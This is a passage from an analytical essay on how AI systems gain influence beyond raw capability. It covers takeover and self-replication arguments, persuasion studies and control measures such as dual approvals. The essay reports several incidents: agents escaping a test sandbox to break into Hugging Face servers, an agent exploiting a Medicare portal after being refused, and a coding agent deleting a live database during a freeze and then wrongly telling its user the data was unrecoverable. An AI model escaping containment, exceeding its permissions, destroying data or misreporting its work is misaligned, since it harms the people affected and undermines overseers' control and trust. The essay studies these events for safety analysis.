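The pilot also shows that people with relevant expertise may lack institutional power. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The board's head, Alan Smith, told AP that the 190 drugs eligible for renewal included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

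State officials refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, they replied that a doctor already reviewed every renewal and that the board had only an advisory role. A footnote added that letters of this kind may come only out of public meetings. On that reading, the letter from 11 doctors did not count as a board recommendation, and even a valid recommendation would not have stopped the pilot. The AI office can stop it, because it can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

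The board still gained some influence. The AI office set up a joint working group with it, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list after the criticism.

### When the rule changes and the software does not

Those drugs were butalbital and flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats. Removing them required no change in what Doctronic's software could do. The state also changed the test for moving to the second phase. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, an average of little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions of its own and with the AI office's approval. The state therefore requires much more evidence before the same software can act without prior review.

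Time limits can have a similar effect. The agreement ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any extension requires a new decision. Without an extension, Doctronic would lose its protection from enforcement even if the software had performed perfectly.

An AI system's permission and power can also change from state to state. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, most states' pharmacy and medical laws assume that licensed humans issue prescriptions. Federal law is another limit. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. An FDA spokesperson told AP that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

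Driverless taxis show both kinds of mismatch. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a driver, though the cars' ability to drive had not changed.

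Cruise could still test the cars with a safety driver on board, so the same software was lawful only with a person in the front seat. The department based the suspension partly on its finding that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, not just on how well the cars drove. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct how the software behaved after a collision, but the suspension remained. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

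### A minister without a function

Albania gave an AI system, Diella, an official title before giving it many duties. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. Prime Minister Edi Rama then made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence" in a cabinet that parliament approved on 18 September 2025, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella was supposed to take part in public procurement, where corruption is a recurring problem.

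A year later, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. A national agency, AKSHI, built and runs it. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director in an investigation into rigged tenders, though there is no sign that anyone used Diella to rig them.

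Diella would have the power to award contracts only if a rule made its output count as an award. Its title alone does not do this, and because the procurement system is unfinished, the officials who award contracts now presumably still have that power. The government has also not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, so if the system did start choosing winners, a losing bidder might not know whose decision to challenge.

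Opposition politicians have challenged Diella's appointment before Albania's Constitutional Court. Radio Nacional's *Sot mblidhet Gjykata Kushtetuese për Diellën* says they want the court to annul parts of two presidential decrees, one appointing the prime minister and the other the cabinet. They argue that the president appointed a minister who lacks the qualities the constitution requires. A ruling in their favour could remove Diella's title without changing the software.

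Rama has since announced a second system, called Gjoni, for other procurement work. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that anyone with concerns could check the process manually. Manual checks would make errors easier to find, but a bidder who found one would still need an official or a court with the power to cancel the award.

Doctronic's software does most of the work of a prescription renewal without holding a licence, while Diella has a ministerial title but no established role in awarding contracts. A survey of official titles would therefore overestimate Diella's influence and miss Doctronic's.

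In the United States, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, has proposed that Congress approve major government uses of AI. The effect of this requirement would depend on what happened to decisions made without approval. Suppose an agency used an unapproved system to reject 40,000 benefit claims. If the agency needed approval only as permission to use the system, Congress might punish it, but the rejections could stand. If the agency had no legal power to decide claims with the system until Congress approved it, the rejections would be void and claimants would not have to overturn them one at a time. Voiding them would protect claimants better, but it could cause disruption if a court later decided that a long-established system had counted as a "major" use.

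### Limits that forbid nothing

Institutions can also reduce an AI system's effects without prohibiting anything. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Taken at face value, the largest increase means that coding activity per release more than doubled.

One likely reason is that before code is released, people may have to review it, test it, decide that customers want it and accept responsibility if it fails. If AI speeds up the writing but not these other steps, unfinished work accumulates. But the two percentages do not establish this explanation. Programmers may also have used AI for experiments they never meant to release, or produced code that was not good enough, and in those cases institutions would not be the bottleneck.

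Utah's first phase has a similar limit because a doctor must review each renewal. If a review takes two minutes, a doctor can approve only 30 an hour, even if the software prepares 30,000. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told AP that he hopes AI will eventually let each doctor manage thousands more patients. Doctors would have to review less for that to happen, since faster software would only make the queue longer.

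### Pressure to loosen approvals

That limit gives companies a reason to seek lighter review. Doctronic chose Utah partly because the state had what Oskowitz called the "most mature AI sandbox", a programme that lets officials waive rules for companies testing AI. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona, according to Fierce Healthcare. Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by a technology investor. If companies can choose among states, a state that requires more evidence may lose their business.

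Utah officials had motives besides competition for their pilot of AI prescription renewals. They told Politico that it could reduce costs and missed medications, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* notes, although they also wanted to support entrepreneurs. The Cicero Institute's director for health policy attributes most of the opposition to doctors' fears for their income, so defenders of existing approvals may also have a financial interest in the outcome.

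Changes to software, as well as to the law, can loosen the limits on an AI system. Oskowitz said that Doctronic could adjust its system to approve more renewals after doctors judged some referrals overly cautious. If the system renewed all of those cases, it would handle about 81% of requests instead of 72%, with no change in the agreement. The AI office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. But Doctronic charged $4 per renewal when the pilot began, and each referral takes up a doctor's time.

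Utah's next pilots were stricter in some ways and more permissive in others. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes tighter limits for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines only for stable patients who already have a psychiatrist. Nolla Health can start new treatment. Its app began prescribing eight acne creams and gels in October 2026, after the state waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber.

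HealthDay reports that a doctor reviews prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions weekly, after they go out. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Before moving to weekly reviews, Nolla must also show at least 95% agreement between its AI and the reviewing doctors. Doctronic's first reviewers did not reach that level of agreement on renewals.

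Unlike Doctronic, Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The board's objections did not get Doctronic suspended, but they therefore did change how the state approved Nolla's later system.

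## Can a capable system gain the other sources by itself?

In most of the cases so far, people either gave an AI system money, connections and authority or withheld them. The main objection to treating these as sources of influence separate from capability is that a sufficiently capable system could get them without anyone's consent. It might earn or steal money, break into other computers and talk people into trusting it. If so, an invoice system working on a fictitious ledger would be harmless only until it was skilled enough to leave the laboratory, and capability would be the only source that mattered in the long run.

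The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an influential version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He objected to the common view that intelligence means academic skill, which a charming or wealthy person can easily outdo. He pointed out that charm and business sense also come from the brain, and that chimpanzees do not run companies. In his best-known example, an AI starts with only an internet connection. It works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive, and the mixture forms a primitive machine that can build better ones.

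In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an advanced system might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The system could use several of these to gain things it lacked. It could use social manipulation to persuade its guards to release it, hacking to take over computers and bank accounts, and economic productivity to pay for hardware. It might not need all six at the start, because a system that was very good at improving its own intelligence could develop the others.

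Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why a system might try. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any long-term goal, so a system that makes plans and understands its situation could have a reason to seek them whatever its final goal is. Carlsmith did not assume that it would succeed. He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

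0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The fifth number, 0.40, is the chance that harmful power-seeking, once it happens, grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Someone who thought capable systems could easily use their skill to gain the other sources of influence might raise it to 0.90, which would increase the overall estimate to about 12%. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

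A system could be good at one of these conversions and bad at another, so each needs its own evidence.

### Capability into money

In the blockchain case described earlier, an OpenAI model without funds found a wallet it could spend from, but the tokens in it were worthless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can bring in real money. In its fundraising experiment, 2,888 people each had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or about a neutral topic. They then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity.

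Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. At those rates, 1,000 conversations would bring in an extra £66 with canvassers or £213 with the AI. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The participants were giving money they had just received to a famous charity, Save the Children, so the AI gained nothing. To keep what it raised, a system would need an account, which usually means getting past an identity check or finding a person willing to hold the money. The experiment shows that AI can influence where other people's money goes, but there is much less evidence that it could build up and keep funds of its own.

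### Capability into technical access

A system that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would no longer depend on the developer's interfaces and permissions. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at AISI divided this ability into smaller skills, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's parameters, and keeping the copies running. They tested the skills with 86 tasks in 20 groups. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 groups. Models could rent cloud servers and copy parameters from weakly protected storage, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

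AISI later reported that success on its tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It ran these tests in controlled settings, and a 60% success rate on separate tasks does not mean a 60% chance of escape. If an escape required four steps and a system had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real system might be able to retry a failed step, but each attempt could alert the developer's security team.

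In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies during tests, which confirms that a system with hacking skill can gain access nobody granted it. Keeping that access is harder, because a company can cancel a stolen login within minutes of noticing the theft. A system that relied on a stolen login would have to stay hidden or finish its work before the login was cancelled.

### Capability into trust

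The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. In three further experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate how far they agreed with a policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the statement by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

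| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours, with a tool based on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
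| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. The second-to-last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.

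The lead depended on how much the AI could write. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

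The AI's advantage depended partly on its interface. A messaging service that limited the length and speed of replies might remove most of the advantage without changing the model. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that authentication and verification systems control access to many platforms, so a persuasive system may not be able to reach its intended audience.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

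The experiments also didn't measure the trust a system would need to gain resources or authority. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a clerk who gives the invoice system a bank password breaks a rule and may lose her job. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of persuading each clerk, independently of the others. If any of 20 clerks could give it the password, it would have a 64% chance of getting it. If two particular clerks had to agree, its chance would be 0.25%. The 0.25% figure is too low if the same story would fool both of them, so the second clerk should check the request with the finance director rather than rely on the system's account of it.

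Hackenburg and colleagues are mainly concerned that persuasive systems could give influence to wealthy organisations that use them, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. In the experiments on policy, the debaters, not the AI, had selected the positions to argue for.

### Capability into legal standing

Even a very capable system cannot make its message count as a prescription just by writing it well. In Hohfeld's terms it has a disability, which only a change in the rules can remove. None of the evidence discussed so far shows an AI system obtaining legal standing through its own efforts. Doctronic's software got its role in Utah because a company negotiated an agreement with officials, and Albania's prime minister gave Diella its title.

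A system might still use someone else's legal standing. Under the New York rule on payment orders, for example, it could sometimes bind a company by using the company's credentials. It could also persuade a person to sign contracts for it. A court might later set these acts aside, but the money could be gone by then. Skill therefore affects legal standing mainly through the other conversions.

### The case for a gap between capability and power

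The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to influence as defined earlier. They break the fear of losing control of AI into two steps, from growing capability to power and from power to loss of control. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep growing indefinitely but think people can prevent them from turning into dangerous power.

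One reason is that for a new AI method to affect society, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations and laws have to adjust. For example, the productivity gains from electricity took almost 40 years to appear after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay by the same authors, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

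Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that systems have to earn access. In their example, if a company told a robot to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" and it stole them, the company would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. But another of their examples suggests that access does not always depend on proven reliability. Hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests. It then missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it had relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Making systems earn access also gives less protection against a system that behaves well until it has enough access to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can manage by testing and monitoring, with other AI systems helping to detect it.

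Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), questions whether intelligence gives as large an advantage as the conversion argument assumes. She argues that humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge and cooperate over generations, so a clever individual does not necessarily outperform a society. Some tasks may also leave little room to do better than a skilled person, and people might refuse to work with a system whose aims they distrust. The point about shared knowledge and cooperation is weaker for AI than for a lone genius, because a model learns from humanity's accumulated writing and can run as thousands of copies.

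Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, since that would make Stalin the most intelligent person ever. Patel's opposite example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world. Such firms would still turn capability into money and influence, but gradually and through existing institutions.

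### Criticisms of the "normal technology" view

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments on persuasion do not refute this, because people lose very little by agreeing with a policy or donating part of a small bonus. They had already criticised a similar test, in which people could give up £20, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. However, a system does not always need people to act against their interests. A finance director might give the invoice system more authority because it has saved her a lot of work, and be right to do so on the evidence she has.

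Another difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI. Any improvement in AI then helps both sides, which makes it hard for AI to outperform those people. It is reasonable to compare an attacker's AI with a bank's security team that has its own AI, but the comparison assumes that the people being attacked have good tools and use them in time. The debaters in the persuasion study could practise with the AI beforehand but had to write their own replies, so the study did not test AI-assisted humans.

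Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that there is no reason to think people are near the limit of abilities such as political forecasting, because these evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that human ability comes mainly from tools and training, not biology, and that forecasting, unlike chess, does not greatly reward extra computation. This is largely a factual dispute about how much room for improvement there is in each task, which could differ between forecasting, persuasion and hacking.

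The technology publisher O'Reilly makes a different criticism, that the essay says too little about scale. At a biased employer, somebody used to have to reject qualified applicants one at a time, but software can reject thousands. The system does not have to seize anything to do this, because the employer has already given it access to every application.

### Luuk's six-step chain

Luuk's competence formula treated an agent's control (the actions open to it) as fixed, but he separately considers how a system might gain control. He sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe, which would take between minutes and a couple of weeks, whereas a slow one would take months to years.

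| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent system exists |
| T2 | It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it does not |
| T3 | If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge fast or slowly |
| T4 | It turns its knowledge into enough control fast or slowly |
| T5 | Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe |
| T6 | It misuses that ability quickly, eventually or never |

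A fast catastrophe follows if the system exists, has the knowledge or acquires it fast, gains control fast and misuses it fast. T5 adds little, because Luuk assumes that knowledge and control together are enough.

The chain helps to locate disagreements. Suppose two people agree that a superintelligent system would have a 30% chance of already knowing enough and, if not, a 20% chance of learning the rest fast. The chance that it has the knowledge in time is then

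0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

They also agree on a 50% chance of quick misuse. If one of them thinks the system has a 10% chance of gaining control fast, her estimate of a fast catastrophe is 2.2%. If the other thinks the chance is 90%, his is 19.8%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine solely because they disagree about T4. These numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on the same point. Yudkowsky's AI needs only one gullible person with a few vials, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect many institutions to stand in the way.

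Luuk argues that new physical technology usually fails at T3, because even a superintelligent system would have to wait for experiments. Bostrom suggested that such a system might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm it until 2012. He relies on separation of duties and approvals through independent channels to counter manipulation, because they prevent one deceived employee from handing over control of anything critical.

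He concedes that this defence is much weaker in purely digital settings. Software can test ideas quickly and in parallel, and a system with the right credentials can transfer money or reconfigure cloud servers before anyone responds. He therefore recommends putting physical steps, such as a key that someone has to turn, back into critical operations. He admits that companies have a commercial incentive to remove these steps because they cause delay.

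Luuk accepts that limits on control would ultimately fail if every complex system contained a flaw that led to critical authority and a superintelligent AI would always find it. Only the AI's own goals would then protect people. He replies that the AI would also have to exploit the flaw before defenders reacted, and that its chances would vary with each network's design. That is a good reason to inspect particular networks, but it does not show that many of them would pass inspection.

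The chain covers only fast catastrophes caused by superintelligent systems. If a system took eight months to gain control of a payment network, it would fail Luuk's test for T4, even though the result could be just as bad. A slower process gives people more chances to intervene, provided they notice it and still want to.

### When people hand the sources over

A system does not need to gain the other sources by itself if people give them to it. Stix and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when advanced AI systems have, or could independently acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment (the system has harmful goals) or an ordinary malfunction.

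They expect society to reach this state eventually unless it carefully manages the economic and strategic pressures on companies and governments to use better systems for more important work. They also consider it highly unlikely that society could avoid a threat of this kind forever, since solving misalignment would not eliminate malfunctions. They propose holding the vulnerable state in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans.

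The argument depends on how the risk changes over time. If a vulnerable society had a 1% chance of a serious trigger every year, independently of other years, its chance of at least one in 100 years would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Over a long enough period, this becomes almost certain. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, the cumulative chance could never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues present a theoretical model without estimating the probability of particular scenarios, so their conclusion depends on whether safeguards can improve faster than AI's role expands.

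They also distinguish three degrees of harm. A "deviation" causes limited damage and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still stop it, perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A society could therefore be vulnerable to a bounded event, such as a week without electronic payments, but not to extinction.

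*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could permanently lose influence even without a sudden trigger or an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people in others. For example, firms that earned most of their income from AI could use that income to lobby for laws that suited them.

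Suppose one firm gives its invoice system authority to choose suppliers, and its costs fall by 4%. Its competitors do the same. Ten years later, suppliers design their products to appeal to these systems, and few employees know how to choose a supplier without them. Finance directors still have formal authority, but the systems have most of the real authority. Each decision was reasonable for the firm that made it, and no system deceived anyone.

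Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI systems to disobey their users. Each system could serve its own firm well while competition made all the firms dependent on AI. One objection is that systems which really served their users would warn them about this process and help them resist it, but no firm could solve the problem by itself.

Another objection is that people could keep their influence through votes and property even if nobody needed their labour. Retired people have pensions and political influence although they no longer work. But their pensions are safe partly because courts and governments still depend on the public in other ways. Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil income, which suggests that a government can respond to workers without depending mainly on taxing them. Norway was already a democracy before it found oil, though, so its example is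 less reassuring for countries with weaker institutions.

People can also take authority back. The UK government could abandon its exam-grading algorithm in 2020 because teachers' assessments were available. If schools had relied on algorithms for 20 years and teachers no longer assessed their students, reversing the decision would have been much harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But they also say that when people must approve every action, either the approval tends to become a formality or the firm loses to less careful competitors. This partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about whether other forms of oversight, such as audits and automatic limits, can preserve human control without making a firm uncompetitive.

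### Observations that would favour each side

Some of these disputes can be tested. The table lists results that would count for or against the claim that capable systems can gain the other sources.

| Question | Would support the conversion argument | Would support independent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An agent without funds earns enough to pay for its own computing power for months | Skilled agents still depend on accounts and customers that people provide |
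| Technical access | Agents complete whole self-replication attempts against ordinary company security | Scores on single steps rise, but complete attempts keep failing |
| Trust | AI persuades trained staff to break a rule at a cost to themselves | Its success falls sharply when staff must confirm requests through another channel |
| Legal standing | A system creates lasting contracts or companies through people it has recruited | Banks, courts and registries usually detect and cancel such arrangements |
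| Handing over | Organisations keep extending a system's authority after serious failures because they have no alternative | Organisations withdraw authority after failures and can work without the system |

The most useful experiments would change capability and safeguards separately. For example, researchers could put increasingly capable models in the same simulated company, where two people must approve any new bank login, and measure how long each model took to get a login. If the time fell from ten days to an hour as the models improved, the rule would not be a limit independent of capability. If it stayed at about ten days, that would support the views of Luuk and of Narayanan and Kapoor.

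A model that made no attempt to get the login would be harder to interpret. It might be unable to get past the rule, have no propensity to try, or have recognised the test. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by instructing the model to try, but this would measure its capability and not how it behaves without the instruction.

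## How are real incidents analysed by source?

An investigator can use the five sources of influence to work out why an AI system caused harm. The procedure has three steps:

1. State the outcome precisely.
2. List what the system had under each source: capability, resources, interfaces, delegated authority and permission.
3. Change one entry at a time, keep the others fixed, and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred.

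Lawyers call the third step a "but-for" test. Propensity should be a separate item in the list because another system with the same skills and access might have stopped.

Suppose the invoice system pays a $4,180 bill twice on a night when the ledger is offline. The outage helped cause the second payment, because the system would have detected the duplicate if the ledger had been available. The lack of a $5,000 ceiling on single payments was not a cause, because the ceiling would have allowed a $4,180 payment. If the outcome to be explained is the company's loss of $4,180 rather than the second payment, the supplier's refusal to return the money is also a cause.

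The test applies to one route at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that an analyst must check for other routes before drawing conclusions about overall risk.

The table applies the second step to four cases. The last, Robodebt, used an automated calculation that few people would call AI.

| Source | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 | Company database, 2025 | Robodebt, 2015–2019 |
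|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finding unknown software flaws | Finding a flaw in a website | Running database commands | Dividing a year's income by 26 |
| Resources | Large computing budgets, leaked logins, help from other agents | Computing time | The company's records | Annual income records, but not fortnightly ones |
| Interfaces | An internal software store | A public web page | A link to the live database | Debt notices and deductions |
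| Delegated authority | To solve test exercises | To research medical spending | To build an application, but change nothing during a freeze | To identify debts |
| Permission | None to leave the test environment | The portal refused access, but a flaw let the agent in | The software allowed deletion | The software issued debts that the law did not support |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see their full ability.

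According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then used flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and logins that people had exposed online, to run code on 41 of the company's production servers and download four private code repositories. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

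Nobody had authorised the attack, so there was no delegated authority to remove. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Firmer instructions might have helped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level. But 1% of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent had found 14 of the exposed logins and shared them with the rest.

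Agents had taken over the package service in late June. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, withdrew a shared login and blocked the weak points it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within days agents had used a different flaw in the same service to get back on the internet. Removing the service altogether would have been a stronger measure than closing individual flaws, although the agents might then have looked for another way out.

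The tasks also mattered. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also worked longer on hard tasks, which gave them more time to find the board, so the ratio does not measure the effect of impossibility alone.

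The role of capability is harder to measure. Most of the transcripts METR reviewed from agents on the board came from an unreleased research model (1,074, compared with 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol). Turning these counts into rates would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. The research model had also trained during a period when agents could use an earlier message board, so it may have differed from Sol in propensity as well as skill.

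### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

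OpenAI told the agency responsible that the agent had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password", so cancelling a login would have achieved nothing. Repairing the portal would have stopped this break-in, and so would using an agent that accepted a refusal. The failed attempt at the Institute supports the point about repairing the portal, because the same agent, with the same task and skills, got in at one site and not at the other. However, it may not have tried equally hard at both.

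The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

The causes are different if the outcome to be explained is that the flaw stayed open. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency then took five days to notice the email, confirm the flaw and act. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why government systems had not detected the breach.

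### The deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his approval. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The deletion required little skill, since any program with permission to delete a database can do so with a short command. Lemkin had already withheld the authority to delete it, but the agent still had the technical permission. If the agent had been able to change only a test copy, its mistake would have done almost no harm.

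Changing the agent's propensity might also have prevented the deletion, but less reliably, because the agent had already ignored a plain instruction. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, so the loss was temporary. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have been permanent, and his trust in its answer would have been one of the causes.

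### Robodebt

Robodebt shows why the third step should include additions as well as removals. The scheme used the averaging described earlier when benefit recipients' reported income did not match their annual tax records and they supplied no further evidence.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Averaging her annual income gives $500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $6,500. Even a far more intelligent system could not have worked out from the annual figure alone when she earned the money. It would have needed her payslips, which are a resource. It could have recognised that it lacked them, but somebody would still have had to let it withhold the debt.

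The government claimed over A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million before it agreed to refunds. It could take money from benefits and tax refunds, and many people paid because they assumed an official notice was correct. The same calculations would have done much less harm if the government had lacked those powers, or if an official had checked each case before issuing a debt.

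The scheme ran for years without a legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the department did not stop using it as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. The earlier discussion of institutional power suggests that a legal limit depends on someone who can recognise an invalid act and refuse to honour it.

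### Why responsibility does not divide neatly

Suppose a break-in required both hacking skill and a stolen credential. It would not have happened if either had been missing, so the but-for test attributes the whole break-in to each factor, and the two shares add up to 200%.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group, gives shares that add up to 100%. One imagines the factors arriving in every possible order, credits each with the change it makes on arrival, and averages the results. If the skill arrives first, nothing happens until the credential completes the pair, so the credential gets all the credit. In the reverse order, the skill does. Each therefore receives

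½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

This number is an average over the hypothetical orders in which the factors could be added. Although it is one half, removing the credential would prevent all of the harm. The number also does not measure blame or the chance that a repair will work.

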